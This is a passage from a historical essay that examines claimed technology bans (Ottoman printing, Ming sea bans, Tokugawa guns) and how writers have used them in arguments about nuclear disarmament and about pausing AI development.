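Later writers also changed what Thevet had written. *Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse, 2009) reproduces a passage from Schwartz's article in which the sultans forbid the Turks to use printed books. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) found that historians commonly give a version in which the crime is to practise printing.

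The missing documents do not prove Thevet wrong. Coşgel and colleagues cite an Ottoman scholar who pointed out in 1916 that the archives held no edicts from before 1553. He wanted to show that a colleague could not have seen the decree, but the same gap would explain why a genuine decree of 1485 or 1515 was missing.

The two early decrees on printing that do survive are more informative. In 1588 Murad III ordered his officials to protect two European merchants who were importing printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish, because people had been seizing their goods. He is very unlikely to have done this if his subjects could be executed for using such books. In 1727 Ahmed III allowed Ibrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian-born convert to Islam, and his partner Said Efendi to print in Ottoman Turkish, which used Arabic script. The permission covered dictionaries and works on history, medicine,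 astronomy and geography, but excluded religious law, theology, commentary on the Quran and the traditions of the Prophet. The wording of the decree suggests that the printers had left these subjects out of their own request. Sabev (2025), in *The Müteferrika Press*, considers it an open question whether the authorities forbade such works or the two men never intended to print them.

Al Olama's claim that the Middle East had no printing press for 200 years is false. Two Jewish brothers expelled from Spain opened a press in Istanbul in 1493. An Armenian press followed in 1567 and a Greek one in 1627. Soldiers wrecked the Greek press within months, after Jesuit missionaries had convinced the court that it was hostile to Islam.

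The evidence for a narrower restriction on Arabic script is much better. Pierre Belon, a French naturalist who was in Istanbul in the 1540s, reported that Jewish printers there could not use Arabic type. In 1634 Jacob Roman, a Jewish book collector, planned a book in Hebrew, Latin and Arabic, but expected to print the Arabic in Hebrew letters because "the Turks do not want it" in Arabic script. Sabev favours the historian John-Paul Ghobrial's suggestion that stories of a general ban grew out of such limits on non-Muslim printers.

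Count Marsigli, an Italian soldier and scholar who knew the language and had lived among Ottoman troops as a prisoner of war, denied that Muslims were forbidden to print. He wrote that the Turks refrained from printing to protect their copyists' livelihoods. He put the number of copyists in Istanbul at 90,000, which is hard to believe for one city. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) presents block-printed poll-tax receipts in Arabic script from the 1690s. The government may have ordered them, or they may be forgeries, so they show that such printing took place but not that it was legal.

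Pearse concludes that there was "plainly a ban in practical effect", whatever its legal form. İstanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)* calls the claims about 1485 and 1515 "unfounded". Pearse is right that Muslims in Istanbul printed no books before 1727, but he infers a ban by assuming that they would have printed them without one. That assumption holds only if enough of them wanted printed books.

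### Demand, scribes and religious authority

There is some evidence that they did not. In the 1590s the Medici press in Rome printed three scholarly works by Muslim authors in Arabic, including Avicenna's *Canon of Medicine*. The French scholar Antoine Galland later saw an Istanbul bookseller struggle to sell a copy, although handwritten copies cost far more. An eighteenth-century inventory in Florence lists 3,906 unsold copies of the three books. Sabev also notes that students, scholars and professional copyists produced plenty of manuscripts, which people could read in endowed libraries or buy second-hand.

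But these were foreign books, and European printers often made mistakes in Arabic. Errors mattered most in the Quran. When a Venetian firm printed the Quran in 1537–38, the Ottomans probably destroyed the copies that reached their ports, and they briefly imprisoned the printer. Weak sales of imports are therefore only a rough guide to how well accurate, locally printed books would have sold.

The period after 1727 is a better test, though an imperfect one. Müteferrika had printed only about sixteen works by his death in 1747, and others revived the press only at intervals. Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* dates the real start of Turkish and Arabic printing in the empire to the nineteenth century. Permission alone clearly did not produce a boom. But the permission excluded religious books, which may have had the largest market. The Ottomans did not officially approve a printed Quran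 until 1874.

An Austrian baron writing in 1747 also mentioned the scribes. He had heard that an earlier plan for a press, under Mehmed IV (1648–87), failed because scribes and scholars opposed it, not because a law forbade it. Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, challenges the picture of scribes and scholars as enemies of the press. The empire's chief jurist approved Müteferrika's project, and judges checked his texts for errors. The people who revived the press after his death were mainly senior religious scholars, and calligraphers helped design its books in the nineteenth century. However, all of this happened once printing was legal, and the same groups may still have resisted it 200 years earlier.

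Coşgel and colleagues offer a religious explanation based on the sultan's own interests, and they set it out as a model. A ruler taxes what his subjects produce, and they pay more readily if they think his rule is legitimate. Let θ stand for how productively he lets them use a new technology, from 1 (no use) up to θ* (the most productive use). Output is S₀θ. The share he can collect is β₀e^(γθ), where γ is positive if the technology strengthens his legitimacy and negative if it weakens it. His revenue is therefore

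β₀S₀θe^(γθ).

The ruler's revenue rises with θ as long as 1 + γθ is positive. If γ is above −1/θ*, he allows the technology freely, and if it is below −1, he suppresses it. In between, he permits it only up to θ = −1/γ. Suppose printing could triple output, so that θ* is 3, and that γ is −0.5. In units of β₀S₀, his revenue is 0.61 with no printing (θ = 1), 0.74 at θ = 2 and 0.67 at θ = 3. He will allow printing only up to θ = 2, although his subjects would produce more at θ = 3.

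Ottoman religious scholars preached in the sultan's name, and one chief jurist ruled that the sultan could take up to half of a harvest. The scholars' influence depended on teaching in person, which cheap books would have undermined. Guns, by contrast, strengthened the army, and the Ottomans adopted them quickly. By the eighteenth century the sultans could rely more on powerful provincial families, so printing was less of a threat to their rule.

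The model shows why a sultan might have restricted printing, but it doesn't show that any sultan did. Nobody can measure γ for a fifteenth-century ruler, so Coşgel and colleagues have to infer it largely from the outcome they are trying to explain. As evidence of a restriction, they also cite the decree of 1727, which describes unveiling printing "like a bride" so that it will not be hidden again. The wording is suggestive, but the decree was written to praise the new press.

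### What each case can support

Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, writes that people who discuss successful bans often bring up the Chinese sea bans, which he dates to 1371–1727, and the Ottoman ban on printing, which he dates to 1423–1727. He calls both "highly debatable, both in content, actual length, and effect", and then turns to better-documented cases. The date 1423 is presumably a slip for 1483, since Gutenberg did not introduce movable type to Europe until the 1440s.

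The Ming court's treasure fleets gave it a capability that no rival could match, yet it ended the voyages and never resumed them, even though some later emperors wanted to. This refutes the claim that states never abandon a powerful capability, but not the narrower claim that they never do so because it might cause harm. For the same reason, the voyages do not belong in the strict base rate that AI Impacts is trying to establish. Their end does show how a government can shut down a programme that depends on state money, by dissolving its offices, reassigning its crews and capping its budget. Private trade grew after the fleets stopped, so the case is a poor cautionary tale, including as an argument against an AI pause.

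The sea bans are more useful for a base rate, as a restriction that the state repeatedly weakened, renewed and gave up. They could also support a cautionary tale, since they held back legal trade for long periods, but that would require estimating how much trade they prevented and separating the bans' effects from those of losing the fleets.

Ottoman printing cannot serve as proof that a technology can be held back, or as a model for doing so, because nobody has shown that a comprehensive ban existed. A base rate should include it only as a doubtful case, or as a case of a limit on Arabic type. It could still be a cautionary tale about that limit, but only with evidence that the limit, rather than weak demand, kept Muslims from printing.

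## The Japanese gun in anti-nuclear writing

Noel Perrin taught English at Dartmouth College and was not a historian of Japan. According to an essay on the Nippon Foundation website, he became curious about Japanese guns as a young soldier in the Korean War. When the American army advanced to the Chinese border, he learned that a Japanese army carrying guns had reached it centuries earlier. Like most Americans, he had pictured samurai with two swords, and he wondered what had become of the guns. *Giving Up the Gun* came out almost thirty years later, in 1979. Most of the short book tells what happened to the guns, and an afterword draws the general lesson.

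### Perrin's argument

To illustrate the belief in inevitable progress that he was arguing against, Perrin used genetics, as Watt reports: once we know how to alter DNA we are bound to alter it, and we will never stop. Perrin's reply, set out in steps, goes roughly like this:

1. By the late sixteenth century the Japanese probably had more guns than any European country, made them better and used them more skilfully. Only their artillery was inferior.
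2. In the seventeenth century they chose to give up the gun for the sword, and they kept to that choice for over two hundred years.
3. They prospered in the meantime.
4. So a technically able society can give up an advanced weapon without ruining itself.
5. So technical progress is not a force beyond human control.
6. So people could give up nuclear weapons.

Perrin cared most about the fifth step. Rain's *Giving Up the Bomb*, a magazine review of the book, quotes his complaint that people talk about progress as if it were "semi-divine". He calls progress "something we can guide, and direct, and even stop".

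The second premise is wrong as it stands, since Japanese warriors and farmers kept their guns. Even if it were true, the last step would depend on what "could" means. The premises would be enough for an existence proof, but using Japan as a model would also require that the United States and the Soviet Union of 1979 resembled Tokugawa Japan in whatever made the change possible there.

In the book, Perrin seems to want only an existence proof, since he grants that Japan is "no exact analogy to the world's present dilemma about nuclear weapons". He goes further in a passage on the Nippon Foundation site, where he says that Japan's experiment "should be a model for the whole world". That passage reads as though someone had translated it into Japanese and back, so the wording may not be exactly his.

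By Perrin's own account, the third premise held only until 1853, when a stronger navy arrived. The Japanese had done well without guns until then, but they hurried to get them back. His subtitle dates the whole episode from 1543 to 1879.

Perrin drew a second lesson, that "a no-growth economy is perfectly compatible with a prosperous and civilized life". Watt could not see how the story proved that, and he was right, because the number of guns is not evidence of what Japan produced or how its people lived. There is some evidence that Tokugawa Japan was comfortable. Another essay on the Nippon Foundation site describes how the people of Edo sorted the city's rubbish for fertiliser, metal and fuel as boats carried it down to the bay. It also quotes the British traveller Isabella Bird, who saw the northern plain of Yonezawa soon after the shogunate fell and called it "a perfect garden of Eden".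 But the same essay credits Japan with a "production revolution" that economised on capital and materials, and an economy can grow while doing that.

The anti-nuclear argument doesn't need this second lesson and is probably stronger without it. A government can dismantle its warheads without giving up economic growth, and readers who would welcome disarmament may be put off by the idea of giving up growth.

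### Early readers

Early responses to the book were favorable. Edwin Reischauer, a former American ambassador to Japan, praised it as "thought-provoking and a delight to read". Kirkus Reviews called the episode history's one instance of "successfully turning back the clock" and took it as proof that this can be done.

If Japan really was the only instance, though, the odds of getting rid of nuclear weapons look poor. The Kirkus reviewer also mentions Perrin's observation that Europeans disliked guns for the same reasons as the Japanese: better weapons killed more people faster and made the individual fighter count for less. The Europeans' protests failed. So disliking a weapon is not enough to get rid of it, and an anti-nuclear writer who relies on Japan has to explain what else led the Japanese to give up guns.

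The reviewer in Rain, who signed as CC, was less interested in that question. CC paired Perrin's book with *The Dangers of Nuclear War*, a collection from a symposium held by Pugwash, the movement that brings scientists together to discuss disarmament. Its fifteen contributors described the weapons and the chances of their use, and called for wisdom, imagination and political will. CC advised people to read Perrin first, because the Japanese story would make it less inconceivable to take the "leap of faith" that disarmament requires. Even so, CC thought it a "wild stretch" to imagine the world's rulers setting their power aside.

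Here the Japanese case serves mainly as encouragement, which had some value in 1979. One of the Pugwash passages that CC quotes describes the greatest peril as fatalism, the habit of assuming that nations cannot accept new patterns of conduct. A single example can weaken that habit, but only if it is true, and CC repeats the parts of the story that have held up worst, including the claim that a wise Ieyasu gradually got his country to give up guns and paid gunsmiths not to make them.

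Watt, who wrote histories of the French army mutinies of 1917 and the German revolution, enjoyed the story but doubted its moral. One of his reasons was that Japan was feudal, though he did not explain why that mattered. One reason it matters is that the gun threatened the standing of the samurai, who ruled the country and so stood to gain from its decline. The bomb adds to the power of the governments that own it, and those same governments would have to give it up. The reading sheet from MIT OpenCourseWare includes a question about whether Western culture can give up a technology that is destructive "but gives power to a certain group", and Perrin's story offers little reason to think it can.

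Not everyone who admired the Japanese hoped to copy them. In a poem on Everse Radio, the speaker praises the samurai for throwing their muskets into the rivers, asks whether we could do the same with "jets and bombs and fire", and answers "no, and no again".

Enomoto suggests that the book may have fascinated people who dreamed of a world without nuclear weapons. Scholars of small-arms control later took an interest in it too. One of them, Kenki Adachi, used it to illustrate "norm-grafting", in which a new rule gains acceptance because it is linked to an old one, in this case the samurai's reverence for the sword.

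### A Japanese theory of disarmament

Perrin's Japanese translator was Heita Kawakatsu, an economic historian who later became governor of Shizuoka prefecture. The first Japanese edition, published in 1984, replaced the English subtitle, "Japan's Reversion to the Sword", with one that means roughly "disarmament learned from Japanese history". The 1991 paperback had reached its tenth printing by 2017.

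Kawakatsu almost certainly also wrote the unsigned essay that quotes Perrin on a "model for the whole world". The essay belongs to a set of English texts on the Nippon Foundation's site. The first text in the set, *Early Modern Japan and the Road Not Taken*, disputes the usual account of the modern age as a passage from farming to industry led by Britain, and looks for its origins in the seas of Asia instead. *Maritime Asia as the Pivot of Globalization in Historical Perspective*, which Kawakatsu wrote under his own name, opens with the same challenge.

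Kawakatsu accepts Perrin's facts and says that Japanese firearms specialists brushed the book aside over "a few minor factual errors". That understates their objection, which was that the central claim was false. He does not accept Perrin's explanation for the return to the sword. By his summary, Perrin gave three reasons: the Japanese wanted to restore a code of ethics that guns had damaged, foreigners already thought the country too strong to invade, and the Japanese despised a Western culture of guns, Christianity and commerce. Kawakatsu finds some truth in each, but he doubts that ethics and taste could have settled the matter, because a nation's survival depends on its readiness for war.

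Kawakatsu himself attributes the reduction in arms to a theory of government. He argues in the Nippon Foundation's *International Law Based on the Global Reality of War* that in Europe the jurist Hugo Grotius treated war as a lawful right of sovereign states, and states armed themselves accordingly. The Tokugawa took up Neo-Confucianism, in which order spreads from the ruler's virtue to the family, the country and finally the world. The Confucian scholar Hayashi Razan entered Ieyasu's service in 1605 and advised four shoguns. China and Korea held similar views and ranked other countries by how civilised they were rather than how strong. Kawakatsu thinks a gradual reduction in arms was almost guaranteed in such a world.

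This explanation is more ambitious than anything in Perrin because it covers both why Japan's neighbours left it alone and why its rulers wanted fewer guns. But it fits the evidence badly. The Ming emperors were also Confucian rulers, yet Yongle went to war with the Mongols and Annam. Within Japan, the shogunate relied on hostages rather than virtue to keep the lords obedient.

The end of the story makes Japan a still weaker model. According to the Nippon Foundation essay, Japan sent a mission to America and Europe in 1871–73, and its official report concluded that in a world of strong and weak countries the abolition of armies was "unthinkable". The government introduced conscription in 1872 and began making its own rifle in 1880. Kawakatsu regrets this and doubts that the Western order built on firearms deserves to be called civilisation. But by his own account, disarmament lasted only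 while every power within reach shared the same outlook, and one set of armed newcomers was enough to end it. Nuclear disarmament on this model would need all the nuclear powers to change their outlook at about the same time.

### Japan as a small world

lupusyonderboy found a better way to use the case in a 2021 series of posts that starts from nuclear weapons. Critics such as Watt treat Japan's isolation as the reason it can teach other countries nothing. lupusyonderboy treats it as the most instructive thing about the case. Many countries have got rid of nearly all their guns while the rest of the world kept them, as Japan did after 1945. Tokugawa Japan, by contrast, was about as close to an enclosed system as a complex society gets. If the whole country stands for the Earth, its warring houses stand for the Earth's warring powers, and disarming the lords is like disarming the states.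 He admits that to see it this way you have to "squint and turn your head just so".

The objection about neighbours does not apply to worldwide nuclear disarmament. In Diamond's account, European princes failed to keep guns out because neighbouring princes still had them. The Earth has no neighbours, so if every state gave up nuclear weapons, there would be no armed outsider to fear.

The lords of Japan did not agree among themselves to disarm. Tokugawa Ieyasu defeated his rivals at the battle of Sekigahara in 1600, and that victory allowed his government to take hostages, restrict fortifications and place loyal lords where they could watch the others. No nuclear power has defeated the rest, and none is likely to do it as Ieyasu did, because a losing state, unlike a beaten lord with matchlocks, could destroy the winner's cities with its last few missiles.

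The United States came closest to Ieyasu's position, between 1945 and the first Soviet test in 1949. An article on the History News Network describes how the scientists campaigned after the war for international control of the bomb, while the government wanted control that rested on an implicit American monopoly. Neither got its way, and having the only atomic bombs did not enable the United States to stop the Soviet Union from building one.

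The shogun kept his own guns and remained Nagahama's chief customer. A worldwide version of the Japanese arrangement would leave one government with the bomb and the power to forbid it to everyone else, which most opponents of nuclear weapons would not want. David Kopel, an American gun-rights advocate whose work Enomoto discusses, argued that Japan could remove its guns because it was an isolated island under a totalitarian dictatorship, and that free countries should not want to copy it. Kopel relied on the same faulty history as Perrin, but he was right that the shogunate's controls depended on powers that few people would grant to a world government.

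Japan is no evidence that states could achieve by treaty what Ieyasu achieved by conquest, because nobody there tried. States might still manage it, and a defender of the closed-world version could argue that only the result matters. But the arrangement in Japan did not outlast the government that enforced it. In the 1860s, as the shogunate weakened, the lords bought rifles and overthrew it.

Even old weapons could come back into use. lupusyonderboy reports that the new government found thousands of matchlocks in storehouses, fitted them with modern firing mechanisms and used them against rebellious samurai. Some soldiers still carried converted guns from the 1600s against Russia in 1904. A world without nuclear weapons would still have people who knew how to make them, and probably some of the material. Cheating would also matter more than it did in Japan, because fifty hidden warheads could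 threaten everyone, whereas a lord's fifty hidden guns could not threaten the whole country.

lupusyonderboy has another reply, this one to the historians who say that guns simply became irrelevant once Japan was at peace. He would be happy, he writes, if the world dropped its nuclear arsenal for the same reason. This changes the argument, since it no longer requires anyone to resist a temptation. A different article on the History News Network makes a similar case from the hand mortar, an early gun for firing grenades. With a little too much powder the grenade sailed over the enemy's heads, and with too little it landed among the gunner's own side. Nobody outlawed or "disinvented" hand mortars. Armies dropped them because they were dangerous and not very useful.

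Nuclear disarmament then depends on whether the weapons are useful, and the governments that own them plainly think they are, if only to deter attack. An anti-nuclear writer would have to persuade them otherwise, and the Japanese case doesn't help, because guns lost most of their military use in Japan after the fighting had stopped for other reasons. If nuclear disarmament followed the same course, the hard part, getting the great powers to stop fearing one another, would have to come first.

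### What the nuclear powers did instead

States did reduce their nuclear arsenals after Perrin wrote, though not in the way he hoped. In 1986 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed abolishing nuclear weapons at a meeting in Reykjavik. *Why the hawks started worrying and learned to hate the Bomb*, in the London Review of Books, credits that meeting with bringing abolition into mainstream politics. It also quotes Jonathan Schell, who wrote in favour of abolition, on problems whose only real solution lies "beyond the pale of current political acceptability".

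The two leaders agreed to eliminate only one kind of nuclear weapon, the intermediate-range missiles that both sides had deployed in Europe. They decided that a total ban on these would be easier to verify than a partial one, because an inspector could prove a violation by finding a single missile, without counting the rest. By 1988 each side was destroying its own missiles while the other watched.

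This was a partial renunciation by two armed rivals, neither of whom had beaten the other, so some disarmament is possible without a victor. Inspection partly filled the role that conquest had played in Japan. But both sides kept thousands of other warheads and the ability to strike back. The agreement ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of breaking it.

Most of the other agreements limit nuclear weapons without abolishing them. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the main steps of the 1990s. START I, which capped American and Russian long-range weapons, came into force in 1994. In 1995 states extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. That treaty lets five countries keep the bomb for now, though they promise to negotiate towards disarmament, and the other members promise not to acquire it. A ban on all nuclear tests followed in 1996, but it has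 not taken effect because some of the states required to ratify it have not done so. New START, the last treaty capping the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

The ministry's list also includes the Chemical Weapons Convention, which negotiators completed in 1992. It bans an entire category of weapons and provides for on-site inspection. Governments can therefore write the kind of treaty Perrin's readers wanted, but they have not been willing to apply one to the weapons that the strongest governments rely on.

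In July 2017 a United Nations conference adopted a treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright. Kazumi Mizumoto, writing in Japanese on the treaty and Japan's role, credits the non-nuclear states that pushed the negotiations through, as well as campaigners and the citizens of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But every nuclear-armed state opposes the treaty, and he thinks it will have little practical effect without them. Countries that rely on American nuclear protection, including Australia, the members of NATO and Japan, have also stayed out.

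The history of nuclear weapons since 1945 looks more like historians' current account of Tokugawa Japan than like Perrin's. In both cases the weapons were kept but largely not used in war, so Enomoto's question about why Japan showed such restraint also applies to the nuclear powers. The answers probably differ, because the shogunate could punish a lord who started a war, while nuclear states have mostly had to rely on fear of retaliation.

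South Africa is the only country to have given up a nuclear arsenal that it built itself. It made six bombs and took them apart around 1990, as the Cold War and white minority rule were ending. Perrin could not have known of this in 1979, but it is a much better example than the Japanese gun for someone who wants only to show that a state can give up a working nuclear weapon.

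## The cases in the dispute over slowing AI

In 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that people should give up some technologies before anyone had built them. His essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" was about genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (building machines from single atoms and molecules), whose products might one day copy themselves. He thought computers could be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030. He considered defences, such as a shield of tiny machines to destroy runaway ones, but decided that the shield would be as dangerous as the machines it was meant to stop. The remaining option was "relinquishment: to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous", a passage Maas quotes in his essay for Verfassungsblog.

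Joy used a recent example, the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for anyone else. The weapons would take enormous effort to develop but very little to copy, so American research could have ended up arming terrorists and hostile states. This case is closer to AI than anything in Tokugawa Japan, because a country with a powerful rival gave up a weapon out of self-interest. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme, so the example shows only that one side can stop.

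Joy expected his three technologies to be harder to police than nuclear weapons. Governments had developed the bomb in their own laboratories, but companies were pursuing these technologies for profit, and inspectors would need access to those companies. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a reply from May 2000, called his thoughts about relinquishment "unrealistic" and accused him of ignoring people who had studied the subject longer.

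### Samurai and genetic engineering

The environmental writer Bill McKibben brought the Japanese and Chinese cases into this debate. In his book *Enough* (2003), he asked readers to reject nanotechnology, advanced robotics and the genetic engineering of children. In her review for The New York Review of Books, Margaret Atwood lists his examples of people who declined to use something they had: the samurai with guns, the Chinese with sea power, the world with the atomic bomb, and the Amish, who judge each new technology by social and spiritual criteria.

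Reason's *Enough Already*, a hostile review in a libertarian magazine, quotes McKibben at more length. He says the Chinese emperors burned the treasure fleet, destroyed the records of its voyages and made it a capital offence to build a boat with more than two masts. Thus "a great people turned its back on a promising technology". His claim about the records is nearly backwards, because officials destroyed them to stop an emperor from sending out new fleets. McKibben also says Japan outlawed firearms for two centuries because the samurai found them crude.

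The Reason review replies that the rulers of both countries, not their people, made these choices, and did so to protect their own power. The samurai had an obvious interest in keeping guns away from peasants: "The peasants didn't relinquish firearms; their masters did it for them." The review is also wrong about Japan, where villagers in some domains owned more guns than the warriors did. But its objection does not depend on who owned the guns. Anyone who offers the shogunate as a model has to explain how a country with elections would copy it, and McKibben knew this was a problem. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Please, sir, could I have less?'*, he admits that only authoritarian governments have had even remote success in denying progress.

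His Amish example avoids that difficulty, since Amish people can leave. The reviewer in Reason uses the same example against him, arguing that if the Amish can decline a technology while their neighbours use it, nobody needs to decide for everyone. This argument is fair if the consequences fall mainly on the people who choose, as the reviewer thinks they do with genetic enhancement, but it is a weak reply to someone who fears that AI could kill everyone, including Amish people who never used it.

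### Restraint as an ordinary event

Later writers relied less on single striking stories and more on lists. In an essay, Maas answers Joy's question with sixteen groups of examples. Six of the groups are long delays, each with a different cause. For instance, English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Electric cars had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s, then lost it partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine. The Tokugawa "ban" is Maas's example of a delay caused by government policy.

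The other ten groups are technologies that people planned or began and then dropped. Edward Teller, the physicist behind the American hydrogen bomb, had plans for a weapon 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but no one built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned weapons designed to scatter radioactive dust. A Soviet committee stopped an early version of the internet. All ten groups date from the twentieth century, and many involve a government's decision, so Maas could remove the Japanese case without weakening the list much.

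Maas also argues that historians undercount restraint, because weapons that nobody built are easy to overlook and people later assume that they would never have worked. That is plausible, but failed attempts at restraint can be hard to see too. An official who argued for stopping a project and lost may have left just as little trace. Maas also grants that in some cases the people in charge dropped a project because they thought it would not work or would cost too much.

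Maas calls restraint a backup strategy, and does not conclude that it would be easy or wise for AI. The projects that governments dropped on their own tended to need many years of work before they brought benefits, to belong to a single institution, or to be unpopular. He thought in 2022 that these features were weak or missing in AI. Public opinion soon moved. By April 2023, almost 70 per cent of Americans in a YouGov poll supported a six-month pause, according to Human Progress. The other two features are still missing, because many companies and states develop AI, and it earns money long before anyone reaches the systems Maas is worried about.

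Katja Grace (2022), a researcher at AI Impacts, wrote *Let's think about slowing down AI* for people who already feared AI but regarded slowing it down as a radical idea. She replies that people hold back valuable technologies all the time. Her examples include nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), genetically modified food, and the moratorium that biologists placed on some of their own DNA experiments in the 1970s. She adds that progress is often slow even when nobody is trying to slow it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though about 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses.

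AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list last updated in October 2023, puts rough values on three cases that its researchers had investigated:

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups oppose the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
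| Trials that deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for Covid-19 | Ethics boards slow medical research |

The list also includes cases that nobody at AI Impacts had yet checked, such as the genetic engineering of humans and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The only pre-modern entry is dietary rules, which are listed as occurring in most or all human cultures.

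Modern cases have several advantages. A researcher can often find the decision, interview people who took part and estimate what it cost. Many of the governments were elected, which answers the objection in Reason, and they traded with countries that carried on with the technology. The motive is also closer to the motive for slowing AI, because people feared harm, whereas Ming officials were trying to stop the palace from spending money. These cases can't show that restraint lasts for centuries, but a supporter of a pause doesn't need to show that.

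The cases also give opponents of slowing AI some support. Grace reports that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. She thinks some of the caution in her examples was probably excessive. Her list is good evidence that societies can slow a technology, but it provides no evidence that they choose the right ones to slow.

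Grace also has an answer to people who say that rivalry makes slowing AI impossible. In her model of an ordinary arms race, two players each decide whether to build weapons. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Each does better by building, whatever the other does. Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is a probability p that everything is destroyed, in which case both players lose ten units, and whoever built has still paid the cost. Building alone is then worth

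9(1 − p) − 11p = 9 − 20p,

compared with 0 if both players hold back. If the other player builds, building is worth −1 − 10p, compared with −10 for holding back. With these payoffs, a player should always build when p is below 0.45, never build when it is above 0.9, and do whatever the other player does in between. Grace works through the case of p = 0.5.

She acknowledges that she made up the numbers, but the model captures a real difference between AI and guns. A Japanese lord was in something like the first kind of race, because a matchlock was far more dangerous to the enemy than to its owner. A government that thought advanced AI would probably kill its own citizens would be in a different kind. But each player acts on its own estimate of p, and it takes only one confident player to start building.

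### Bans that only postpone

Kevin Kelly's essay on The Technium treats the same cases as failures. Kelly looked for every large-scale prohibition of a technology in the past thousand years, meaning an official injunction against a specific technology by a nation, a religious group or a whole culture, and found about 40. By his figures, Japan outlawed guns for a century, Ming China banned exploration ships for three hundred years, and an Italian ban on reeling silk lasted two hundred. Hardly any other ban lasted as long. He plotted each ban's duration against its starting year and concluded that bans have become shorter as technology has sped up.

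But he included only bans that had ended, which could by itself have produced much of the trend. A ban that began ten years before he drew the chart could appear only if it had lasted less than ten years, while one that began 500 years before could appear with any length up to 500 years. The chart also had no place for bans still in force, which a supporter of slowing AI would most like to know about.

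The individual figures are also doubtful. Kelly says the Japanese gun ban lasted 100 years, McKibben says 200 and Maas says 250, but the shogunate licensed guns and never generally banned them. Finding only 40 bans in a thousand years shows that governments seldom ban technologies, but not how often their attempts fail.

Kelly concludes that bans only postpone a technology, but postponement is all that supporters of a pause are asking for. Grace complains that people tend to treat any delay that can't last forever as no delay at all. In *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient*, published on the day the 2023 pause letter began circulating, McKibben is willing to wait a very long time, since the sun will last for a few billion years. Admirers of AI often praise its work on protein structure, which helps in developing drugs. McKibben writes that if human scientists needed "a generation or two"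 to do the same work, some people would die for lack of a drug, but that would be better than risking extinction.

Kelly accepts that a delay can be useful. He says the Amish benefit from it, and that a better technology might appear in the meantime. For AI, that would presumably be a system that someone could show to be safe. His more troubling claim is that bans last little longer than the technology would have taken to become obsolete. Developers now replace their leading models within months, so a rule that set its limit at one model, as the 2023 letter did with GPT-4, would soon have needed rewriting. But a government could instead restrict training compute or a dangerous ability, and neither goes out of date as quickly as a product.

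### Printing presses and treasure ships

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind who later became head of Microsoft AI, agrees with Kelly about what usually happens but wants to change it. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar define containment as the ability to monitor, curtail, control and perhaps even close down technologies. The book opens with a chapter called "Containment Is Not Possible" and presents ten steps towards containment after its thirteenth chapter, "Containment Must Be Possible".

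The printing press is one of the book's examples of a technology that had consequences its maker did not intend. In an excerpt published in *From the Page*, Suleyman (2025) writes that Gutenberg only wanted to make money from Bibles, but his press helped set off the Scientific Revolution and the Reformation and became a grave threat to the Catholic Church. Thomas Edison wanted the phonograph to record people's thoughts and was horrified that people mostly used it for music. The makers of refrigerators did not intend to damage the ozone layer.

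These examples show that inventors can't foresee what people will do with their inventions. They are weaker evidence that containment fails, because neither Gutenberg nor Edison was trying to contain anything. Governments later agreed to phase out the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, and the agreement worked. Printing also spread at different speeds in different places, as the Ottoman case shows.

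The obvious objection to Suleyman is that the need for containment does not make it possible. His best defence is that he defines containment as much more than a ban. A government that monitors training and can withdraw a dangerous model has partly contained AI, even if it never stops anyone from developing it. He also writes that decisions made "at the source" can shape what happens, even though nobody can control the final result. This is a case for controlling AI early, whether through a pause or by other means.

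Human Progress draws a much simpler lesson from Ming China: pausing AI would be a mistake. Its article begins with the Song dynasty, which led the world in technology before the Mongols conquered it in 1279. The Ming rulers who later drove the Mongols out blamed the conquest on Song openness. They imposed a dress code, brought back examinations that rewarded Confucian orthodoxy over new ideas, and restricted shipping. China stagnated, and Europe overtook it.

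To show how promising China's position once was, the article quotes Harold B. Jones, who wrote that an "early fifteenth-century futurist" would have bet on China. But the Song dynasty had been gone for more than a century by then. The Ming had ruled since 1368 and had imposed their first sea ban in 1371. On Jones's view, China still had the best prospects in the world a generation after the policies that supposedly ruined it began.

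The damage may have taken longer to appear, but slow damage from long restrictions is a poor guide to the effects of a short pause. Nearly 200 years passed between the first sea ban and the legalisation of private overseas trade in 1567, almost 400 times the six months proposed in the pause letter. The article never explains how a six-month pause would turn into the decades of delay it warns about.

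The Ming case could support a better argument, that temporary restrictions are hard to end. The court renewed its sea ban several times, whenever it worried about pirates or rebels, and an AI regulator might likewise always find a reason to extend a pause by another six months. This worry is reasonable for a pause with no clear end, and more so for a halt as long as the one McKibben would accept. But the Ming ban also weakened over time, because provincial officials wanted the trade. AI companies and their customers would push at least as hard to end a pause.

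### Whether anyone can choose

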